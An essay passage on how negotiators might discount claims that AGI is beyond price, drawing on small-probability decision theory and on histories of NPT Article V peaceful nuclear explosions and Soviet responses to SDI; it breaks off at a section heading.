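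Monton thinks that, within reason, each person may choose a different cutoff, which is awkward for a negotiation. Buffon's cutoff is about 200 billion times higher than Monton's, so two governments could both follow the rule and still disagree about every claim whose probability falls between the two. They would also have to agree on the period over which to measure the probability. A man who runs Buffon's risk every day has about a 3.6 per cent chance of dying within the year, a risk that many 56-year-olds buy life insurance against.

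*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999 squared, and so on. Each swap seems worth taking, because it multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only a tenth of one per cent. But after 50,000 swaps the ticket has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person dies that night.

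Someone who uses Buffon's cutoff and puts no limit on the value of extra years would accept 9,205 of these swaps and refuse the next, though it is as good as the ones he accepted. By then he has traded a certain year of life for a 9,999-in-10,000 chance of dying that night, so the cutoff has hardly protected him from the devil's offers. Kosonen argues more generally that no cutoff excludes all the objectionable gambles without also excluding acceptable ones, though a vague cutoff might soften the difficulty. In a negotiation, a claim with one chance in 11,000 of being true would count for nothing, while one with a chance in 9,000 could still push the price as high as the claimant liked.

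### A chain of conditions for AGI

Whether a cutoff affects the claim that AGI is beyond price depends on how probable the claimed payoff is. The table below lists five conditions that must all be met for the payoff to occur. The probability given for each is invented and assumes that the conditions above it have been met.

| Condition | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives within the treaty period | 0.5 | 0.5 |
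| This state gets there first | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Its lead lasts | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| The system stays under its control | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| The payoff is as large as claimed | 0.05 | 0.001 |

If a claim has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true and the claimant names a payoff of $10 quadrillion, the expected value is $10 trillion. The probability is ten times Buffon's cutoff, and Condorcet's and Monton's cutoffs are even lower, so none of the three would justify ignoring the claim.

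The answer depends heavily on the guesses. With 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.1, the product is about one in 136. With 0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.01, it is about one in 37,000, which Buffon would ignore. A counterparty that found both versions equally plausible would have to average the two probabilities, which gives about one in 270, rather than adopt the lower one. Doubt about the figures therefore makes the claim harder to ignore, as long as some of the plausible figures are fairly high.

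A counterparty could also add conditions to the chain. Four more, each with even odds, would lower the probability from one in 1,000 to one in 16,000. This is fair only if the new conditions are separate from the old ones. Once a state has a lasting lead and a system under its control, many of the further conditions a counterparty might list have already been met, so their probabilities should be close to 1.

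### Slicing the payoff

The simplest form of the rule, which Kosonen calls Naive Discounting, drops each outcome below the cutoff, scales up the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and compares expected values. To apply it, someone has to decide what counts as one outcome. Suppose that the state's dominance might begin in any of 20 different years, all equally likely, and that each version has a probability of one in 20,000. A counterparty with Buffon's cutoff can then drop all 20 and treat the claim as worth nothing, even though their combined probability of one in 1,000 is above the cutoff.

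Almost any outcome can be divided in this way. Beckstead and Thomas point out that ten years of happy life could count as one payoff or as many slightly different ones, and that a discounter who divides the years finely enough would not care whether he received them. One remedy is to treat equally valuable outcomes as the same, but the 20 versions would remain separate because dominance that starts a year earlier is worth slightly more. Kosonen notes that extinction on one day and extinction on the next would also count as different outcomes, and that a discounter could then ignore extinction however likely it was.

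Tail discounting avoids the problem by ranking all the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignoring both ends. An outcome counts only if there is a large enough chance of getting something at least as good and a large enough chance of getting something at least as bad. The ends matter only for breaking ties. Splitting an outcome into less likely ones does not change its place in the ranking, so it does not affect the result.

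If the claimed payoff is the best outcome on the line, its 20 versions occupy the top one-thousandth of the probability. With Buffon's cutoff, tail discounting removes the best one in 10,000, which is the two most valuable versions. The other 18 stay, with a combined probability of about 0.0009, or nine-tenths of what the claimant started with. Tail discounting therefore favors the claimant here, and only a cutoff above one in a thousand would remove the claim completely.

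Tail discounting does limit what a claimant can gain by claiming a larger payoff. Suppose the chance of a payoff of at least $10 quadrillion is one in 1,000, the chance of at least $100 quadrillion is one in 10,000, and the pattern continues without end. Each tenfold step adds about $23 trillion to the expected value, so the total is infinite. With Buffon's cutoff of one in 10,000, payoffs above $100 quadrillion are ignored, and those between $10 quadrillion and $100 quadrillion contribute about $23 trillion. That sum is still enormous, but it is finite, and the claimant cannot raise it without arguing that the larger payoffs are more likely than the counterparty thought.

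### Paying for something one already had

Ignoring small probabilities has other problems. A ticket with a tiny chance of a million dollars is better than no ticket, but Naive Discounting values them equally. Using the ignored outcomes to break ties solves this case but not slightly harder ones. Kosonen gives an example with a cutoff of 3 per cent. One gamble offers a 50 per cent chance of $10 and a 1 per cent chance of $100, and the other offers a 49 per cent chance of $10 and a 2 per cent chance of $100. The second gamble is better because it replaces a 1 per cent chance of $10 with a 1 per cent chance of $100. Naive Discounting ignores the $100 prizes, values the gambles at about $5.05 and $5.00, and picks the worse one. Tail discounting values both at about $5.11 and correctly uses the extra chance of $100 to break the tie.

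Tail discounting still violates a principle called independence. Under this principle, someone who prefers X to Y should also prefer a given chance of X to the same chance of Y, if the gambles are otherwise identical. Kosonen explains how violating it leads to a loss, using a close relative of tail discounting with a cutoff of 2 per cent. An agent would rather have nothing than toss a coin to win $1 or lose $1 million. But suppose that the toss is part of a larger gamble, which pays $1 with 98 per cent probability and otherwise leads to the toss. The chance of losing the million is now only 1 per cent, so the agent ignores it and sees a 99 per cent chance of $1. If the agent got nothing instead of the toss, the chance of $1 would be 98 per cent, so the agent prefers the gamble that includes the toss.

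Now suppose the agent holds this gamble and knows that, if it leads to the toss, somebody will offer to cancel the toss for free. The agent also knows that it would accept. Accepting would lower its overall chance of $1 from 99 to 98 per cent, so at the start it will pay almost a cent to prevent the offer. It then has its original gamble minus the fee, though it could have kept the gamble for free by refusing the offer.

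Nobody is likely to try this on a foreign ministry, but a treaty could produce the same pattern. A government might pay to remove an exit clause because the probability of the disaster it guards against is below the government's cutoff today, even though the government would be desperate to use the clause if that probability rose to one half. One way out that Kosonen considers is resolute choice, which means making a plan at the outset and sticking to it. Governments find this difficult, as Fearon's account of broken promises suggests.

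Claiming to *know* that the grand payoff will not happen doesn't help. In Kosonen's example, a lottery player has a ticket that pays a modest prize for guessing at least five of seven numbers. He knows that he will not guess all seven, so a ticket that pays a great prize for all seven seems worthless. But if five of his guesses turn out to be right, he will no longer know that the other two are wrong, and he will want to swap tickets, even though today he would pay to prevent that swap.

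A coalition that pays for restraint has to worry about small probabilities that add up. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If each operator ignores that chance, nobody fires and the asteroid hits, though together they would almost certainly have stopped it. Similarly, forty governments might each think their own contribution had one chance in 20,000 of preventing a disaster. Under Buffon's cutoff none would pay, although the contributions together had about one chance in 500. The members would have to apply the cutoff to the coalition's joint effect, so what one member should do depends on what the others are being asked to do.

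### Whether tiny chances should decide

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a cutoff. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an article on utilitarianism.net, compares a charity that is certain to save one life with another that has a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000. The second saves ten lives in expectation, and so does a third with a 0.1 per cent chance of saving 10,000. Anyone who prefers the second charity to the first because it saves more lives in expectation has no obvious place to stop as the probability falls and the number of lives rises.

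Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, ranking an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough payoff above any certain good. It may be timid, sometimes ranking a gamble above any alternative with a very slightly lower probability, however large the alternative's payoff. Or it may be intransitive, ranking A above B and B above C but not A above C. Tail discounting is timid, as is any theory that puts an upper limit on value.

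Timid theories can have strange implications. Suppose a machine has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid theory might imply that this is at least as good as a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any number of lives. Now suppose that engineers modify the machine so that it saves 10,000 lives in 99 of every 100 cases where it would have saved 1,000, and 999 lives in the remaining case. That is surely an improvement. The next modification raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998, which is better again. After 1,000 such modifications, the machine has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves nobody. If every step was an improvement, the final machine is better than the original, and the timid theory is wrong.

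Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. According to Kosonen, Wilkinson shows that anyone who rejects it must give up one of two principles. The first is that a gamble is better if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. The second is that what we should do does not depend on distant events that we cannot affect. Kosonen also reports that the two principles contradict each other in some cases, which weakens the argument because the fanatic cannot keep both either. Beckstead and Thomas add that reckless theories conflict with other plausible principles, and that these theories rank even the tiniest chance of an infinite reward above any certain finite reward.

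Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities, including tail discounting, either gives verdicts as fanatical as the ones it was meant to avoid or produces circular preferences. Letting the cutoff vary with the context does not solve the problem.

Most of this dispute concerns goods that seem to have no upper limit, such as the number of lives saved. A treasury that pays for restraint can gain or lose only a limited amount, so it can refuse the devil's swaps, which trade a little probability for a much larger payoff, without deciding whether very small probabilities should be discounted.

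Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, tries to discourage Pascal from paying the mugger without ignoring probabilities below a cutoff. A friend reminds Pascal that he is bad at estimating tiny probabilities. Suppose that half of all muggers have one chance in 10^16 of being honest, the other half have one in 10^20, and Pascal can only guess at random which kind he faces. Each mugger offers enough happy days to give Pascal an expected profit of 50 per cent on his own estimate. Whatever he guesses, the real chance that the mugger is honest is about one in 2 × 10^16. If he guesses the higher figure, the offer is worth about 0.75 of his wallet and he should refuse. But if he guesses the lower figure, the mugger has to promise so many days that the offer is worth 7,500 wallets.

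Pascal should therefore plan to refuse the muggers who seem honest and pay the ones who seem especially shady, which neither he nor his friend finds reassuring. Allowing for error lowers some expected values, and Russell thinks people may well overestimate tiny probabilities more than they underestimate them. But the reduction is always finite, so a large enough offer still outweighs it. A counterparty that multiplies five rough guesses has good reason to allow for error, but doing so will not protect it from a near-infinite claim.

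### The muggers nobody mentioned

The muggers in these stories claim magic powers. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour replaces the magic with stakes that Pascal's descendant can look up. A stranger in a pub says that a secret organisation is preparing a plague that will end humanity. The local brewery also makes vaccines and needs £2 for its electricity bill, so buying the stranger a pint would save everyone. The descendant puts the probability of the plague at one in a billion and that of the brewery story at one in a million, which together make one in a quadrillion. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, about 10 quadrillion people could live on it, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Buffon would ignore a probability this small, but Monton's cutoff is about one in two quadrillion, so a philosopher who follows Monton might have to buy the drink.

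The stranger then warns Pascal that he faces the same problem in everything he does. Driving to one shop rather than another might cause a collision with an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that he could invent an equally good story about the other shop, so the risks cancel out. The stranger answers that the two stories need not be equally probable, and that with so much at stake, even the smallest difference in probability determines which shop he should choose.

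Hiller and Hasan's "many muggers" reply, that unmentioned rewards for refusing offset the one on offer, is a more careful version of Pascal's answer. They think an improbable possibility still counts unless the opposite choice carries an equal one that offsets it. For example, the small harm done by the greenhouse gases from one car journey counts against the journey.

This condition also handles cases where a risk is sliced into negligible parts. The mugger points out that the chance of his knocking Pascal out in any particular quadrillionth of a second is negligible, and asks why Pascal worries about it. Pascal steps back because doing so lowers the chance for every one of those instants without raising it for a matching set of others.

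The reply applies to only part of the claimed payoff from AGI. A state that signed an agreement might still get new medicines and faster growth, perhaps later or through a shared project, so at least some of their value cancels. The value of sole dominance does not cancel, because a state that stops cannot achieve it, and Balfour's stranger would be right to point this out.

The claimant's own chain contains a better counterweight, so the counterparty does not have to invent a rival mugger. The probability that AGI arrives, that this state is first, that its lead lasts and that it *loses* control of the system is also 0.02. If one such failure in 20 is as bad for the state as the grand payoff is good, the loss has a probability of one in a thousand and cancels the payoff exactly. If the claimant thinks it would keep control nine times out of ten, the expected loss shrinks to about a ninth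 of the expected gain, so the argument depends on the probability of keeping control, which the two sides can discuss.

Hiller and Hasan's last point is that someone with unlimited powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet, so the mugger's asking for it counts against his story. Similarly, a state that says its AGI option is beyond price and then negotiates over the price gives others reason to doubt that it believes what it says, but this leaves open how likely the payoff is.

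### What the rule leaves alone

None of the cutoffs is high enough to exclude AGI itself. Kosonen cites a survey published in 2018 in which AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2061 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Brundage forecasts 2027 for computer-based work. Even a 1 per cent chance of AGI arriving during a treaty would be 100 times Buffon's cutoff. In the chain above, a state has a one in 50 chance of gaining a lasting lead with a system under its control, and no serious version of the rule would ignore that either. Only the final step, from a large and lasting advantage to one worth almost anything, comes near the range where a cutoff might apply.

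A counterparty that wants to ignore this last step needs a cutoff above one in a thousand, and it would have to apply the same cutoff to the risks it fears. Kosonen collects estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as human extinction within a century, and a deliberately conservative one is at least one in a thousand. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a broader category, at one in ten. If the conservative figure is right and the risk is spread evenly, the chance of such a catastrophe during a ten-year treaty is about one in 10,000, which is Buffon's cutoff. A government that took this view could hardly dismiss a one-in-a-thousand gain while asking others to help guard against a loss ten times less likely. A government that shared Ord's view could consistently ignore the claimed gain and still act on the risk, because its estimate of the loss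 is much higher.

Tail discounting complicates this symmetry. It ignores an outcome only if the total probability of outcomes at least as extreme in the same direction is very small. Kosonen argues that extinction does not meet this condition, since there is a real chance of a future full of suffering that would be worse. A rare loss can also count because something equally bad might happen anyway. Suppose a race to AGI has a 1 in 20,000 chance of destroying the counterparty, and an unrelated nuclear war has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. The total chance of destruction is then above Buffon's cutoff, and the part the treaty would remove counts in full.

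Kosonen also describes a version that ranks the changes a choice makes rather than its final outcomes. The treaty removes a risk of one in 20,000, which is below the cutoff, so under this version the counterparty should pay nothing for it. A counterparty may use either version, but it has to use the same one for the claimant's gains and its own losses. If it judges its own losses by final outcomes and the claimant's gains by changes, the claimant can fairly accuse it of choosing the rule to save money.

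## Peaceful nuclear explosions and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1957–2000

Every discount described so far requires an estimate of how likely the claimed payoff is, and a claimant can always dispute the estimate. The negotiators of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons, avoided this problem. Several governments objected that the treaty would also deprive them of nuclear explosives for digging canals and harbours, a use that might one day be worth a great deal. Without trying to settle how much, the nuclear powers promised to carry out the explosions for other countries at low cost if the technique ever proved practical.

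### The price of an explosion

In 1949 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Vyshinsky, was already talking at the United Nations about irrigating deserts and cutting through jungle, as Shaker (1980) recounts in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, set up Project Plowshare in 1957 to find civilian uses for nuclear explosives. According to ENR's *Project Plowshare*, a paper at a 1959 symposium in San Francisco described a 59-mile canal to be excavated with 651 nuclear devices. In 1962 a single explosion, the Sedan test in Nevada, moved 12 million tons of earth and left a crater 1,280 feet wide. The commission wrote in its *Annual Report to Congress for 1963* that work there had "conclusively proved" that such explosives could safely move earth on a large scale.

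The main attraction was price. In *Industrial Development*, which gave companies figures for their own planning, the commission put the cost of making and firing a device of a few tens of kilotons at about $750,000. A device of up to 5 megatons, perhaps a hundred times as powerful, would cost about $1 million. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and a megaton is 1,000 kilotons.) Shaker reports a 1964 charge of $600,000 for 2 megatons, when the same energy from TNT would have cost about $200 million. The devices were also small enough that one of 25 kilotons would fit down a borehole less than a metre wide, whereas the equivalent TNT needed a cavity 30 metres across.

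Even with cheap explosives, however, a canal would have been expensive. The 1964 charges excluded safety studies, site preparation, transport, and placing the device in the ground. At the small-order prices in *Industrial Development*, the 651 devices for the 59-mile canal would have cost about $490 million to $650 million. A 1965 estimate for a sea-level canal across Panama put the explosives and firing at roughly 15 per cent of the total cost, so even free devices would have saved no more than that. The Panama project might also have displaced about 30,000 people.

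### How the canals reached Geneva

The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament negotiated the treaty in Geneva, where Shaker served on the Egyptian delegation. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted other countries to renounce all nuclear explosives, arguing that nobody could distinguish a peaceful device from a weapon. The United States raised the subject of peaceful explosions in mid-1966. In March 1967 it proposed that nuclear powers offer them as a service if they proved feasible and the 1963 test-ban treaty allowed them. In June its representative asked the other countries to give up "one technology, without denying themselves the benefits of that technology".

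Brazil replied on 4 July. Its delegate, Azeredo da Silveira, said that giving up peaceful nuclear technology would mean accepting an "irreversible status of inferiority and dependence for which nothing could compensate", according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Tenth Meeting* (1967). This is close to the claim that AGI is beyond price. He cited private companies' work with the US Atomic Energy Commission on Plowshare as evidence that business saw the technology's possibilities. The United States could hardly dismiss his claim as empty talk, because its own commission had been telling Congress much the same thing.

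In the same speech, Silveira did say that Brazil could conceive of renouncing nuclear explosives if every nation did so at the same time, including those that already had them, and if only one international organisation had authority to make them. He asked whether the nuclear powers would agree to this, presumably knowing that they would not.

Mexico also expected developing countries to want nuclear explosives for what its delegate called "gigantic civil engineering works", but it accepted that others would carry out the explosions. When the American and Soviet drafts of August 1967 mentioned the benefits of peaceful explosions only in the preamble, Mexico proposed a binding article. The two powers included one in their next drafts, in January 1968, and after further Mexican amendments it became Article V.

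### Article V, clause by clause

The obligation falls on "each Party to the Treaty". Mexico had wanted to place it on the nuclear powers, but Britain had no programme of this kind and objected that it might have to develop one for the benefit of others. Because all the parties shared the duty, no particular government had to make the technology work.

Under Article V, each party undertakes to take "appropriate measures to ensure" that the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions reach others. The January draft had said only that parties would co-operate, and India's delegate complained that this was no binding commitment. The final wording was firmer but still vague about what parties had to do. In 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that the article did not define appropriate measures, oblige the United States to develop any particular application, or set a level of effort or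 a timetable.

The treaty refers to "potential benefits from any peaceful applications of nuclear explosions". American officials took this to mean applications that were already developed and commercially available, so in their view the United States did not have to conduct experiments in other countries. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, described a planned service in which American staff would make the device, take it to the site, place it in the ground, arm it and fire it, and the customer would pay.

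The phrase "in accordance with this Treaty" refers back to the ban on transferring nuclear explosives, so a supplier could sell an explosion but had to keep custody of the device throughout. The article also requires international observation. Under guidelines adopted in 1972 by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear work, observers would watch the device around the clock to check that it stayed in the supplier's custody.

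Parties without nuclear weapons were to receive the service "on a non-discriminatory basis". The United States promised that foreign customers would pay no more for devices than American customers, that there would be no shortage once the technique was practical, and that it would not use access as a political bargaining tool.

The price of the device had to be as low as possible and exclude research and development costs. The State Department explained that the United States had already spent much of the research and development money on weapons and would have done so without the treaty. The concession therefore cost the United States very little, but it could be worth a great deal to the customer. Shaker cites an estimate that a superpower could supply explosives for as little as $350,000 per megaton, while a country that paid for its own research and development would spend about $50 million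 per megaton, so buying would save it more than 99 per cent.

Countries could obtain peaceful nuclear explosion services directly from a nuclear power or through an international body. The international route required a special agreement, and negotiations on it were to start as soon as possible after the treaty took effect.

### Why the promise was cheap

Article V is an early example of a contingent payment, compensation that is owed only if the claimed benefit appears. A cash settlement would have required agreeing beforehand on the canals' value, and the claimant would have gained by exaggerating. Under Article V, the supplying states' expected cost was the probability that the technique would work, multiplied by whatever they lost on each explosion they supplied. This did not depend on the size of the claim, so a country that said a canal would save it a billion dollars would get the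 same explosions at the same price as one that said a trillion.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a claimant sees an 80 per cent chance that a nuclear-dug canal would work and save it $1 billion. It values the option at $800 million. The counterparty puts the chance at 5 per cent and thinks the option is worth $50 million, so no cash offer is likely to satisfy both sides. If supplying the explosions below cost would lose the counterparty $100 million, promising to do so has an expected cost of only $5 million. The claimant, on its own estimate, keeps almost everything it feared losing. The more sincerely it believes in the canal, the more the promise should be worth to it. (Proposals to offer states a share of future AI benefits rely on the same reasoning.)

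A claimant that turns down such a promise may therefore not believe its own claim, or may want the technology for some other purpose. But it may also doubt that the promiser will deliver. Brazil expressed this doubt when Silveira warned that a nation's political will was neither stable nor steady, and that non-nuclear countries would be staking their progress on the goodwill of the nuclear powers.

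This worry was reasonable because the states that had made the promise controlled much of the research that would determine whether the technique worked. The less they spent on it, the less likely they were to have to deliver what they had promised. Some members of Congress worried that Plowshare was moving too slowly for the United States to meet its obligations under the treaty. Officials assured them that the work would continue and grow.

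### Few customers, then a ban

The canal and harbour projects were the first to run into legal trouble. The 1963 test-ban treaty prohibited explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country where they took place, and digging a canal with nuclear explosives throws earth into the open air. In December 1968 the United States set off Schooner, a 35-kiloton cratering test in Nevada, and sampling stations in Canada detected its radioactivity. Excavation on any useful scale would have required the parties to amend the treaty or make a new one.

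The American programme turned to fracturing rock deep underground to release natural gas. Industry paid 40 per cent of the cost of one such project and 84 per cent of the next, which was more credible evidence of interest than any speech in Geneva. Plowshare had a budget of $13.7 million in 1970, but by 1977 funding for peaceful explosions had fallen to about $1 million. The United States carried out no such tests after 1973. *Nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes*, a report from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, dates the end of the programme to 1977 and attributes it to fading industrial interest and public concern about the environment. The World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* gives 1975 instead. Shaker adds that conventional methods proved preferable for the projects considered under Plowshare.

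The Soviet Union went much further. Nordyke (1998), in *The Soviet program for peaceful uses of nuclear explosions*, counts 122 explosions between 1965 and 1988, using 128 devices to study 13 applications. Yields ranged from 0.01 to 140 kilotons, and the vast majority were between 2 and 20. More than half of the explosions either made storage cavities in salt for gas condensate or sent shock waves through the ground to map deep rock. A technical report with the same title concludes that several applications, including this mapping and the stimulation of oil wells, appear to have been worth their cost, with minimal risk to the public.

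Some peaceful explosions were therefore useful, but on a far smaller scale than the canals and harbours discussed in the debate. Soviet planners in 1970 were still considering larger projects. *Review of the Soviet program on nuclear explosives for the national economy* includes a proposal that would have needed about 250 explosions.

Hardly anyone tried to use Article V. In 1971 Madagascar asked the IAEA about blowing up a rock that obstructed a harbour project. France, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union offered experts to assess the idea, but nothing came of it. Egypt considered using nuclear explosives to dig a channel from the Mediterranean to the Qattara Depression, a low-lying part of its Western Desert, and generate electricity from the falling water. An IAEA mission visited in 1976 and completed a preliminary screening. When an IAEA advisory group reported in 1977, Egypt's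 was still the only request for which the agency had needed to use its new procedures. In 1975 eight countries pressed for a meeting to conclude the special agreement that was supposed to follow the treaty as soon as possible, but the three nuclear powers in the treaty opposed them and left the matter to the IAEA. The agreement had still not been concluded by the end of the decade.

No nuclear power ever carried out an explosion for another country under Article V. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones. It has not entered into force, but in 2000 the NPT's review conference, a meeting of its parties held every five years, agreed that Article V should be interpreted in light of the test ban, which in effect ended the promise.

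The United States had long held that a comprehensive test ban must cover peaceful explosions, because any of them could help weapons research. A conditional promise is worth less than it appears if the promiser can later help to outlaw what it promised, although by 1996 few countries had any use for peaceful explosions.

### Who accepted the offer

Article V seems to have worked as a bargain with countries that mainly wanted canals and harbours. Mexico wrote much of it and joined the treaty. Brazil had claimed the same benefit and received the same offer but stayed out, so something other than the benefit must explain the difference. In November 1967, the two countries were still arguing over whether a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons in Latin America allowed peaceful explosions, according to a diplomatic report published by the Wilson Center (1967).

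India had a security reason to refuse the treaty. A declassified record in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* shows that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi wanted to keep the option of producing nuclear weapons because of China and Pakistan. Cheap explosions for civil engineering would not have protected India from either neighbour. On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device that it described as a peaceful experiment, and the following year it presented the results to an IAEA panel in Vienna. *India and the NPT* (Weiss, 2010) describes a "dual track" in which India built weapons while criticising the treaty system as discriminatory.

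India had been open about its security concerns, however. *NPT@50*, an account from the Indian defence institute IDSA, reports that after China's first nuclear test India's negotiators asked for security safeguards for states without nuclear weapons, reductions in existing arsenals, and access to peaceful technology. The nuclear powers had answered one of these demands, but it was not the one that mattered most to Gandhi.

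The 1975 review conference agreed that nuclear powers could also supply peaceful explosions to countries outside the treaty. Shaker suggests that the aim was to dissuade some of them from developing their own. India could now have had the service without signing the treaty, but it objected that the arrangement would give the nuclear powers a permanent monopoly of the technology. Shaker argued that once the benefits were available to all on favourable terms, a country would have no need to make its own explosives unless it wished to keep the option open as a matter of principle or to conceal a military purpose.

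Brazil may have been sincere about the principle. Silveira had said that the country would gain from mastering the technology as well as from using it to move earth, because the research would spill over into other industries. Article V offered nothing to replace those research gains, so Brazil's refusal does not prove that it was lying about the benefits. The refusal does show that canals and harbours, the easiest of the claimed benefits to picture and to price, were not what kept Brazil out of the treaty.

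Brazil joined the NPT in 1998. By then it had signed the test-ban treaty, and its constitution barred all non-peaceful nuclear activity, as Brazil noted in a paper for the United Nations (2015) review conference. Much else had changed in thirty years, so the terms Brazil accepted in 1998 are weak evidence of what it would have accepted in 1967. But it did give up the right to make peaceful nuclear explosives, a loss Silveira had said nothing could compensate for, and it did so after the nuclear powers had stopped offering to carry out the explosions.

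## The Strategic Defense Initiative in US–Soviet arms talks, 1983–1987

Mexico could accept a promise about canals because its safety did not depend on whether nuclear digging worked. In the 1980s, however, the Soviet Union faced a claim about a technology that might have determined whether it could deter an attack. On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed that the United States find a way to intercept ballistic missiles before they reached American soil, which he hoped would make nuclear weapons obsolete. The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), had no office of its own until spring 1984 and did not produce a working system during the negotiations. Soviet negotiators still made limits on SDI a condition for cutting their own missiles.

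The United States made the claims about SDI's payoff but never said what concessions it would accept for giving the program up. The Soviet Union offered concessions and kept increasing them, although a commission of its own experts had concluded that the most ambitious weapons were unlikely to exist even as prototypes before about 2000.

### How an unbuilt defence raised the price of cuts

Much of the evidence on Soviet thinking comes from Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, which draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry at the Communist Party's Central Committee. The Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in late 1983, when American intermediate-range missiles began to arrive in Europe. A year later it agreed to return, after insisting that the talks also cover weapons in space. Podvig found that this demand had little to do with SDI in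 particular. Soviet officials believed that neither side could safely cut its missiles while the other was free to build defences against them. The two countries had limited such defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972.

In an invented example, a Soviet planner has 10,000 warheads, expects an American first strike to destroy nine in ten of them, and wants 500 of the survivors to reach their targets. Without an American defence he needs 5,000 warheads, so he can agree to halve his force. If he expects a defence that can stop 1,000 warheads, he needs 15,000. Halving his force would leave him 500 survivors, all of which the defence could stop. The same defence would stop at most a tenth of an attack by all 10,000. Even a defence that does not exist yet can affect the bargain, because the planner is deciding now what force he will have in ten years.

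Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, made a similar argument to the *New York Times* in October 1987, saying that cutting each side to 6,000 warheads would in theory let the United States build an effective shield. *The Soviet Negotiating Position on SDI*, a secret CIA paper from the following month, cited the interview and judged that Moscow saw large numbers of offensive weapons as its hedge against a sudden American advance. Soviet delegates had told the Americans in 1985 that the United States might deploy a defence before it had finished testing it, and had given the atomic bombs dropped on Japan as a precedent.

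Soviet officials also feared that SDI would produce offensive weapons. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, argues that historians have neglected this fear, which explains why Soviet diplomats spoke of "space-strike weapons". A laser strong enough to destroy a rising missile might also hit targets on the ground, with almost no warning. Two American analysts, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, calculated in 1985 that lasers able to stop a missile attack could burn down a country's cities, taking minutes for each. Physicists advising the State Department concluded in March 1986 that such weapons were feasible but much less effective than nuclear ones, and Reagan gave Gorbachev the same assurance that October. But Gorbachev had already told him in a letter that governments judge a weapon by its capabilities, whatever its owner says it is for.

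Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, never accepted Reagan's largest claim. In Time's *An Interview with Mikhail Gorbachev*, he called a guarantee of invulnerability "sheer fantasy", then said that even a defence of limited capability would be very dangerous.

### What the Soviet experts concluded

Shortly after Reagan's speech, the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons production, asked a group of scientists, officers and industry officials to assess the technology, with the physicist Evgeny Velikhov as chairman. SDI's early plans relied heavily on directed-energy weapons, such as lasers and particle beams, and the Velikhov commission concluded that nobody was likely to deploy prototypes of these before about 2000. Soviet industry had learned in the 1970s how hard such weapons were to build. Terra-3, its programme to develop high-power lasers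 for missile defence, ended in 1978 because the lasers could not do the job. Karnofsky's adjustment depends on experience of this kind to scale down a rough claim.

The estimate agreed well with the Americans' own planning. According to the CIA's *Soviet SDI Response Options* (1987), SDI's managers had endorsed a three-phase deployment by June 1987, with space-based directed-energy weapons arriving only in the third phase, from 1999. The first phase, planned for 1992 to 1995, would probably use interceptors that destroy a missile by hitting it. Velikhov's finding did not cover these, so a Soviet general could accept it and still worry about the early 1990s. Some officials worried about an even earlier deployment, and one source told the CIA that the Americans might be able to launch such interceptors within two years.

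The experts also expected countermeasures to be cheap. Soviet engineers could shorten the time a missile's engines burned, rotate the missile so that a laser could not heat one spot, or add decoys. One design gave a heavy missile eight separate second stages, so that a defence would have eight targets to hit much earlier in the flight. Other projects would attack the American satellites directly. Soviet estimates that Podvig found in Kataev's papers put the cost of the main group of anti-satellite projects at about 5 per cent of that of the Soviet programme of ground-based missile defences, and less than 1 per cent of that of the Soviet space programme meant to match SDI. Podvig warns that Soviet cost figures are very unreliable, and the second comparison understates the relative cost of the countermeasures because the space programme's total included launchers and satellites that the country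 wanted anyway.

CIA analysts made their own estimates, in 1982 roubles, of what possible Soviet responses would cost, without judging whether any would work. Overwhelming a defence with extra long-range missiles would cost about 73 billion roubles over ten years, twice what they otherwise expected the Soviet Union to spend on those missiles. Going around it with bombers and cruise missiles would cost about 33 billion. A few hundred anti-satellite interceptors would cost less than 10 billion, and 1,200 of them about 25 billion. The analysts concluded that Soviet claims of a quick and cheap answer were probably too optimistic for anything beyond a quite limited response. But a limited response would have only a modest effect on the economy, and it might well be enough against a defence that worked poorly.

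### The July 1985 decision

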